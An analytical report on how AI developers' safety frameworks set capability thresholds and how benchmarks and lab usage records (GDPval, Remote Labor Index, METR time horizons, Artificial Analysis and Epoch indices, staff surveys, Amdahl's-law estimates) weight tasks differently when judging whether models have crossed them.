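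A framework that tracks only measurable dangers can leave out a serious one. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list for further research, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It gives nuclear risks priority in that research because it expects them to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI also split its model autonomy category into three. It still tracks self-improvement, but it moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to the research list because it considered its understanding of those threats too immature.

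OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so no level of persuasive ability can cross a threshold there. Under the first version, a model would have been Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the solutions lay with society. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the need for society to act doesn't excuse the company from acting too.

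Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, so an extremely manipulative but otherwise ordinary model could cross a threshold under Google's framework but not under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for legal compliance, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks and weapons.

### Whether "weighting" describes these thresholds

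A developer could object that none of this is weighting, because nobody multiplies scores by weights and adds them up. The companies work out how a model might cause severe harm and ask whether it has the necessary abilities. If their analysis of the threat is right, the list of tasks follows from how weapons and computer networks work, and an assessor isn't free to choose a different one.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, because under a weakest-result rule the only thing that matters about a task's weight is whether it is zero. But choosing which tasks to list still sets the weights, since each listed task gets a weight of one and every other task gets zero.

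The choice of which tasks to list can by itself greatly change the crossing date. In the invented example with four releases and a cut-off of 0.75, release 1 crosses if the list includes only software. Adding attacks on hardened computers moves the crossing to release 2, and adding office work moves it to release 4. If the list also includes laboratory science, no release crosses. Anthropic made this kind of change when it moved from the entry-level researcher to the whole staff.

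Many of the thresholds aren't strict lists, either, so an assessor has to weigh a model's strengths against its weaknesses. This applies to judging whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices, and whether it is as useful as a mid-career engineer. The model might save researchers hours of debugging but waste some of that time with badly designed experiments.

The objection does point to a difference between threat models and definitions of AGI. Whether a definition should count wages or hours depends largely on its purpose, but a threat model also makes claims about the world, which can be wrong. If a well-resourced team could easily manage without the rare specialists that Anthropic regards as the main barrier, the threshold would give weight to the wrong task. Experiments can help correct such mistakes, but the trial Karnofsky mentions shows how slowly the evidence can arrive.

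## Test sets that weight tasks differently

The frameworks describe most capability levels in words, so developers rely heavily on test results to judge whether a model has reached one. Test designers choose the tasks and how much each one counts, usually for some purpose other than safety. The same model can look well ahead of human professionals on one test and far behind them on another.

### GDPval

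OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those that were mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks involved no physical work. Registered nurses are on the list, but the test covers only the part of their job that they could do at a computer.

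Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

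Wages determine which occupations the test includes, but not how much each one counts. The public part has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so each occupation has a weight of about 2.3%. Private detectives therefore count as much as software developers, who as a group earn many times more. Suppose a model matches the experts on 80% of tasks in an occupation with total wages of $200 billion, and on 20% in one with total wages of $10 billion. Weighting the two occupations equally gives a score of 50%, and weighting them by wages gives 77%.

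Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons.

### The Remote Labor Index

A second test of paid work, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), produced very different results at about the same time. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including video animation, architectural drawings, computer games and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

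In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newly released Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This score counts every project equally, whatever the client paid. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects that each agent completed successfully. By that measure, the best agent of October 2025 earned a little over 1% of the money on offer, which is half its score under equal weighting, because its six successes were cheaper than average.

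If the threshold is work as good as a professional's in more than half of cases, AI crossed it in 2025 on GDPval but had not crossed it by November 2026 on the Remote Labor Index. The mix of tasks explains part of the gap, since the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include much more design, audio and video. Those projects are also longer, and a client can reject the whole product over a single serious flaw, such as a video file that won't play. GDPval's graders compare two documents and may prefer the model's despite a flaw. Each test is a fair sample of only some kinds of paid work.

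Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version called GDPval-AA, in which a panel of AI models does the grading. It reports results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. In June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) set the human experts' rating at 1,000, GPT-5.5 had 1,531 and Claude Fable 5 had 1,818. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 818 points means winning

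1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) = 99%

of comparisons. AI judges may favour the kind of writing that AI produces, so this figure is weaker evidence than human experts' verdicts. In September Artificial Analysis stopped anchoring the scale to human experts and anchored it to an AI model, which makes later ratings harder to compare with people's work.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a few seconds to more than eight hours.

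METR times people with the relevant skills as they attempt each task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It estimates the length of tasks that nobody has timed. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, since people who failed might have needed much longer.

METR then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of the task and h the model's time horizon, the probability of success is

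P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The parameter β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, but the probability is always 50% when t equals h. Increasing the task length from 1 hour to 2 changes the odds of success by the same factor as increasing it from 10 hours to 20.

Solving for the length at which P is 80% gives

h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

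METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. That fourfold difference corresponds to a β of about 1. With the same β, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed 20% of the time on four-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

Jaggedness tends to make the curve flatter, because success depends more on the kind of task and less on its length. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. The first has a β of 1, which gives it an 80% horizon of two hours, and the second has a β of 0.5, which gives it an 80% horizon of half an hour. A policy that required safeguards at an 80% horizon of one hour would apply only to the first model, although the two are equally capable by the usual measure, the 50% horizon.

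Many of METR's tasks are variations on a theme, so METR groups them into families and gives each task a weight proportional to

1/√n

where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times. This is a simple compromise between ignoring duplicates and treating the whole family as one task. Long tasks get no extra weight for being long. They matter because they show where the model starts to fail.

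METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth had probably sped up in 2024. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores on GDPval were rising roughly linearly. These findings are compatible because exponential growth in the horizon can produce a roughly linear rise in scores, at least until they approach 100%. With a β of 1, for example, a model's success rate on an eight-hour task rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% as its horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4, 8, 16 and 32.

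In July 2025 METR compared horizons across several fields, using other organisations' tests. The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in software, mathematics and science questions. In tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings to close, so models would cross any given cut-off almost two years later in computer use than in software if horizons double every four months, and more than three years later if they double every seven. Computer use has improved greatly since July 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

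Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In February 2026 METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was this wide because the model succeeded at nearly every task in the set. A cut-off of one 40-hour working week would have fallen inside it. Extending the measure to months, as the critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposed, would take a lot of skilled work, since timing three people on a single two-month task takes six person-months.

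### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index without setting any weights by hand. The method comes from the theory behind school examinations. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from published results, so models don't need to have taken the same tests.

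The weights follow from the shape of the curve. A small rise in ability raises the expected score by

a × s × (1 − s)

for each point of C. At a score of 50% this is 0.25a, but at 98% it is about 0.02a. A test therefore says most about models that get around half of it right, and very little about models that have almost mastered it. Its weight in judging the best models fades over time, without anybody deciding to remove it.

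The index is useful for comparing models over long periods. For example, GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, while Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, a difference of roughly four months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Astra.

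A single number for ability, C, works well if a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at the others. If a model suddenly becomes far better at only one kind of task, C rises a little and the rest of the jump becomes error in the fit.

### Three scores for Astra in a week

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average whose weights the company chooses and publishes. The current version, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Programmers are a small part of the workforce, so weighting tasks by their share of labour would give coding much less. Weights also differ within a category. AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, counts for 15% of the total, while AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across business software, counts for 5%.

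Artificial Analysis often changes the index to remove tests that the best models have mastered and add private tests that developers can't train for. GPT-6 Astra came out in the middle of several such changes, on 3 September 2026. That day, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as writing that Astra scored 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI listed the scores as 61.2 and 60.9.

The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index, in which Astra led Sol by 4 points. This version added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents called GDP.pdf, removed a set of science questions that had become too easy, and cut the weight of GDPval-AA from 20% to 10%. By 9 September the index was at version 4.3, with a harder test of work in a computer terminal, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 53 for Astra and 47 for Sol. Its page on Astra now gives these figures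 instead of the original tie.

Multiplying the difference between the two models on each test by the test's weight shows how much each test contributed to the six points. Differences in Elo ratings need converting first. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The table applies the same conversion to GDPval-AA, on the assumption that it is scaled the same way.

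| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra minus Sol, in points | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 41 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 10% | 19 | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | −2.3 | −0.2 |

These tests account for about 5.7 of the 6 points. The largest contribution comes from Astra responding more often that it doesn't know the answer. It made up answers to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92%.

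The fall on GDPval-AA may be partly due to lower effort. Astra took an average of 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A threshold depends on what a model can do, so an assessor would want to know whether Astra would do better if it took more steps.

Artificial Analysis had been planning the changes for months and had delayed some to keep the index stable during other launches, so there is no reason to think it chose the weights to favour Astra. Even so, the changes would have disrupted any policy tied to the index. If the threshold had been 60, both Astra and Sol would have been above it on 3 September, and neither would have been on 9 September. Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 65.7 to 53 and lost its lead over Astra.

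Changes to the grading can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, nine times the difference between Astra and Sol at launch. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of AI models, notes that the average of a model's four category scores can differ from its official total, partly because Elo ratings can change after publication. A policy that used such an index would have to name the exact version, keep it running after better tests had replaced it, and re-test new models on it.

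### How an index can miss a dangerous ability

While the index put Astra level with Sol, OpenAI raised Astra's cybersecurity level to Critical. The two results don't contradict each other. The change in a weighted average is

ΔA = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₙΔsₙ

so a large improvement at one task has little effect if the task's weight is small, and none if the weight is zero. The index had no test devoted to cyberattacks. Its terminal test includes some security tasks, but they make up only part of a test that had a weight of 16%.

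Giving cyberattacks a modest weight wouldn't have changed the index much. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. With a weight of 5%, that improvement would have added 1.1 points to the index. A drop of 5.4 points on a test with a weight of 20% would have cancelled it.

At launch, Astra's gains and losses probably cancelled out. Artificial Analysis reported on 9 September that Astra was more accurate on facts and made up fewer answers. If Astra already had these improvements at launch, they alone added about 2 points under the older weights. It was only 0.3 points ahead overall, so it must then have lost most of that gain on other tests, including GDPval-AA.

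The index can still be useful for choosing a model for office work, though Artificial Analysis cautions that it may not suit every use. A general index can also serve as a first filter for safety, because general and dangerous abilities have tended to improve together. But it can't replace a test of the particular danger, and it is least reliable when a developer has trained a model intensively in one field.

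The newest Artificial Analysis index, from December 2026, is about safety. Artificial Analysis says it combines tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It doesn't measure the ability to attack computers, so a very capable attacker could do well on it and a model with no such ability could do badly.

### One model across the tests

| Test | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
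|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 99.9% | 7.8% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a terminal | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
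| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard questions in many subjects | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Routine work across business software | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | About 21% | – | – |
| Intelligence Index at launch | Weighted average | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | Weighted average | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted scale with no maximum | 169 | – | – |

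Most of these figures come from OpenAI's launch post. The Remote Labor Index result comes from Anthropic, and the last two rows come from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI.

Astra does best on puzzles and mathematics, which few people do for a living, and worst on ordinary paid projects. It averages 69% on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index when the four tests are weighted equally. The average falls to 40% when the Remote Labor Index gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each. Percentages on different tests aren't equivalent, but a Remote Labor Index score at least has a clear meaning at every level, because it is the percentage of projects on which the AI matched a paid professional.

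Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, but lower on FrontierMath and AutomationBench. An assessor asking which is closer to a general threshold could get either answer, depending on the test.

Each figure in the table depends on how the test was run and scored. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Willison points out that it scored 62.7% with the test's default software. Astra would therefore have crossed an 80% cut-off in the first run but not in the second. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a safety threshold, because users can build similar software.

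AutomationBench shows how the aggregation rule affects scores. Each workflow has several objectives, and rules that the agent must not break. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a workflow if the agent breaks a rule, and otherwise gives partial credit for each objective completed. Astra scores 68.5% by this method, but it completes every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows. The aggregation rule also affects how the other models rank. Grok 4.6 comes second with partial credit, at 66.7%. Among the full-completion results that Artificial Analysis reports, Fable 5.1 is closest to Astra at 32.1%, ahead of Opus 5.

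GDP.pdf is stricter still, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have an average of 12.75 criteria. Astra passes 31% of the time. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met 91% of them would get about that score (0.91 to the power 12.75 is 0.30). Strict scoring suits tasks where one mistake makes the result worthless, such as a dose calculation, but partial credit is a better guide for a first draft that a person will correct.

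### Work that the tests leave out

Physical work has no weight in any of these test sets. Artificial Analysis has begun to test language models on robots. It started with mechanical arms in its laboratory, and in November 2026 it added a simulated humanoid robot doing ten household and industrial tasks. It publishes these results as research previews, separately from the Intelligence Index. The index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately.

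Projects that last for weeks or months are almost as rare. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each of which covers several weeks of work. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, so a mistake in one task can't affect later ones. Later tasks may come with standard files in place of that earlier work.

In a real project, a mistake in one task can carry over into later ones. Suppose a model does each of 23 tasks correctly 95% of the time, and every task depends on the ones before it. The model scores 95% when the tasks are tested separately, but if it never notices or repairs a mistake, it completes the whole project correctly 31% of the time (0.95²³). People also make mistakes but often catch them later, so long projects depend heavily on the ability to recover from errors. Resetting the files between tasks leaves that ability almost untested,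 but it gives every model the same task each week, which makes the results easier to compare.

The third omission is work that nobody can grade clearly or quickly. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was good, and the outcome of a negotiation depends on the other side. Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance work that requires dealing with the client, and the agents in AA-Briefcase can't ask questions or get feedback while they work. Test builders prefer tasks with a definite answer because they can check them cheaply and consistently.

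Developers have the same reason to prefer such tasks for training, so AI may improve fastest at the work that is easiest to test. In August 2025 METR examined code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 real programming tasks. The code passed the automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use without changes, often because its documentation or accompanying tests were inadequate. Newer tests are meant to cover more of these qualities. FrontierCode, which has a 15% weight in the current Intelligence Index, uses an AI judge as well as automatic checks, and AA-Briefcase uses AI judges to decide which of two reports has the deeper analysis. This brings judgement and presentation into the score, but it also makes the score depend on the judges' taste.

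## Observed work at the laboratories: records and staff surveys

Tests tend to leave out long projects and work that nobody can grade quickly, both of which are common in AI research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their own staff use AI, which cover some of this work. These figures are directly relevant to the thresholds for automated AI research, but they also depend on what each company counts.

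### Google DeepMind's code and its capability index

By the autumn of 2026, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

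Measuring AI's share of the work by lines of code gives a 1,000-line file a hundred times the weight of a 10-line correction, whereas counting changes gives them equal weight. Suppose AI writes one 910-line file of routine tests without help, and people write nine 10-line corrections, which may take most of the thought. AI has then written 91% of the lines but made 10% of the changes.

If Google's September figure for heavy AI involvement (91%) and its figure for repeated human help (88%) describe the same changes, at least 79% of those changes had both (91 + 88 − 100). About 12% went through without repeated human help.

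Google's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

| What counts | Google DeepMind's result | Has AI taken over most of the work? |
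|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | More than 75% written by AI | Yes |
| Code changes | About 12% without repeated human help | No |
| Pace of the capability index | Steady | No sign of it |

For a threshold about replacing a research team, the share of changes is a better guide than the amount of code, because a team that has to keep steering hasn't been replaced. For a threshold about faster progress, the index is more relevant, but it lags because a model released in October reflects months of earlier work. In April, AI was heavily involved in fewer than half of the changes, so a steady index in October doesn't rule out that research sped up over the summer.

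In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His claim and the October finding it seems to reverse could both be true if AI only made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources. Anthropic excludes that case from its own acceleration threshold.

In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that the lab had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier and that these had gradually paid off. Morris (2026) describes the interview at greater length in an Arabic article, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Improve Themselves*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, though Kavukcuoglu considers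 a full cycle without people still far off. Google hasn't published how large that part is. It also hasn't published how much of the recent gain came from automation, so nobody outside the company can convert "a major factor" into a rate of progress.

### Effort and results at OpenAI

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, mostly measure effort. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. But agent-workdays measure running time rather than output, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to repair a program adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours and succeeds.

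Researchers also vary widely in how much they use agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The daily average must be at least $940, because the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $700 to it and the next four tenths contribute at least $240. Kahn takes the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly.

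Which of these researchers should count depends on the threshold. Heavy users may better show what a model can do in skilled hands, if their spending produces results. The median is a better guide to how far AI has changed the company's ordinary work.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, so long outputs get the most weight. A recommendation to cancel a month-long training run might take 50 tokens, and the code for the run 50,000. The small share for planning is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities, but the share would be small even if agents made some of the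 important decisions.

Other evidence is closer to results. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents also succeeded more often at researchers' tasks in July than in January, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An assessor would score the tasks that needed intervention as successes if counting all finished tasks, but would give them zero if counting only those the agent finished without help.

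OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for direction, the interventions don't disqualify the system. The definition gives no weight to choosing the task and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

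In November OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which separates inputs, process and outputs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. They completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours on their own. If the checks get a weight of three quarters and the inference coding one quarter, the average success rate is 66%. Swapping the weights lowers it to 39%, so the agents are above a 50% cut-off only with the first weighting.

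### Anthropic's surveys

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how much AI helps them. They reported using its Claude models in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive as a result. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, and more than half of them thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

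Anthropic then ran smaller surveys for individual models and published the results in the models' system cards, the documents that describe their testing. These surveys also asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Reported productivity gain | Replacing an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Median 100%, mean 220% | None thought the model had reached the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
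| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median 100%, mean 152% | None thought that three months of better tools would make it a replacement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | About fourfold (geometric mean) | One thought it already was a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its tools |

The wording matters because a model could fail as a replacement today and pass once engineers have built better software around it. Asking about the next three months makes the crossing date earlier, which a developer may want if it needs time to prepare safeguards. The answers can also change when someone asks respondents what they meant. Anthropic suspected that following up with respondents would have lowered the numbers for Mythos Preview, as it had for the previous model, but Anthropic didn't follow up this time.

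An assessor who required a majority of yes answers would put all three models below the threshold, while one who required only a single yes would put Mythos Preview above it. Some respondents arguably deserve more weight, since a manager who has supervised many junior researchers knows more about what the job involves than a colleague who mainly writes code.

The samples are very small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 at random, the fact that none said yes would be compatible with about a fifth of all staff believing the model could do the job. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic picked some of the heaviest users of its coding tool, who knew the model well but probably got more out of it than their colleagues did.

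People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present models. But the fact that the programmers misjudged their own speed is still a reason to treat a reported doubling with caution.

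### From hours saved to overall speed

None of these figures directly gives the speed of research. The formula behind the comparison of the acceleration thresholds can estimate it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Again, f is the share of the original hours spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work goes. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from faster hardware.

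If 90 hours of work in a 100-hour project go ten times faster, that work takes 9 hours. The other 10 hours don't change, so the project takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. If only 50 hours go ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours, which is 1.8 times faster.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
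| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Using Google's 75% of code as f would overstate the speed-up, because programming takes up only part of researchers' time. Suppose programming took 30% of their time before AI, and AI now does three quarters of it ten times faster. Then f is 0.75 × 0.30, or 22.5%, and the overall speed-up is 1.25. Any time people spend instructing the agents and checking their code lowers k and reduces the gain further.

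Another easy mistake is to measure the hours after people have adopted AI. In the 19-hour project, the work that AI speeds up takes 9 hours, or 47% of the new total. Putting 47% into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 5.3. If q is the share of present hours, the correct formula is

speed-up = (1 − q) + qk

which gives 0.53 + 0.47 × 10, or about 5.3 again. A time sheet from 2026 and one from 2024 therefore need different formulas, and a company that reports a share of hours has to state which year's hours it means.

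### When the remaining step sets the pace

Both formulas assume that working hours determine how long a project takes, but AI researchers also wait for computers. Suppose a project needs ten days of a researcher's work and then a ten-day training run, during which the researcher has nothing to do. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, weighting by working hours gives a tenfold speed-up, because the training run takes no working hours and so has zero weight. But the training run still takes ten days, so the project takes 11 days instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.8.

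The gain can vanish when projects compete for the same computers. If a company's computers can run 20 large experiments a month and its researchers already design 20, using AI to design 60 won't increase the number completed. Any benefit has to come from choosing the best 20 of the 60. That choice may take an hour a month, so weighting tasks by hours would give it very little weight, even though the month's progress depends on it.

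OpenAI also says that a failure at any step in its own process can constrain the whole loop. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear.

Finding new ideas may be one of those bottleneck tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, developed by human researchers, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's performance gain, although they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results from a single comparison, and agents might do better with a different problem or a researcher's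 hints. But if a project needs a new idea of this quality, writing all of its code faster won't be enough to complete it.

Scientists outside the AI laboratories report that as AI speeds up some of their work, other tasks become bottlenecks. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, or a speed-up of about 1.2 times in a 40-hour week. They put most of the saved time into more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a large demand for checking AI's output. Much of science depends on physical experiments, so these bottlenecks may limit progress more than they do in AI research, where experiments run on computers.

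Doubling researchers' productivity therefore needn't double progress. A simple way to express this is

progress multiplier = u^α

where u is how many times more productive the researchers become and α, the elasticity, is how strongly progress responds. If α is 1, doubling productivity doubles progress. If α is 0.5, it raises progress by a factor of 1.4, and doubling progress takes a fourfold gain in productivity.

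Anthropic used reasoning of this kind in the system card for Mythos Preview. It estimated that the fourfold gain its staff reported would raise the overall pace of progress by well under a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large. If doubling takes a 40-fold gain, the elasticity α is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The conclusion depends heavily on α, which is hard to measure. If α were 0.5, the fourfold gain reported in the survey would be enough to double the pace.

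Extra output may also be worth less than what people did before. Staff usually do the most valuable work first, so the 27% of Claude-assisted work that Anthropic's employees would otherwise have skipped was probably less important on average than the rest. Some of it may still have been very useful, such as a tool that nobody had found time to build.

### More computing power and selected figures

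Laboratory records have an advantage over tests. The tasks come from people who need the results, they involve a large, messy codebase, and a failure wastes somebody's time. The records also include work that few tests cover, such as monitoring a training run for days.

Laboratory records are hard to interpret because several things change at once. In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since its records began in January 2025. This figure rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. If experiments per person rise by 60% while computing power per person rises by 50%, each unit of computing power supports only about 7% more experiments. Agents then account for at most part of the rise, unless they also helped people use the extra computing power.

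Growth in staff and computing power can hide AI's contribution as well as exaggerate it. If a company doubles both and its capability index still rises only at the old rate, AI may have prevented a slowdown or made no difference.

OpenAI's security restrictions in August show that a measured slowdown in research can depend heavily on which models are counted. After early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, where it rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the total across all models fell by only about 2%.

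The companies also decide which tasks enter the figures. OpenAI leaves tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its success rates, and an AI agent classifies the rest. If agents succeed at 50 tasks, fail at 30, and the outcomes of 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, which raises the success rate, or hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which lowers it even if the model is improving.

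A developer has reason to favor both high figures, which attract customers and investors, and low ones, which help to show that a model is below a threshold. Google's figures and Kavukcuoglu's remark served these different purposes within two months of each other. Both could be honest, because a company can choose whichever accurate numbers suit the occasion.

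## Recorded decisions: how thresholds were judged in 2026

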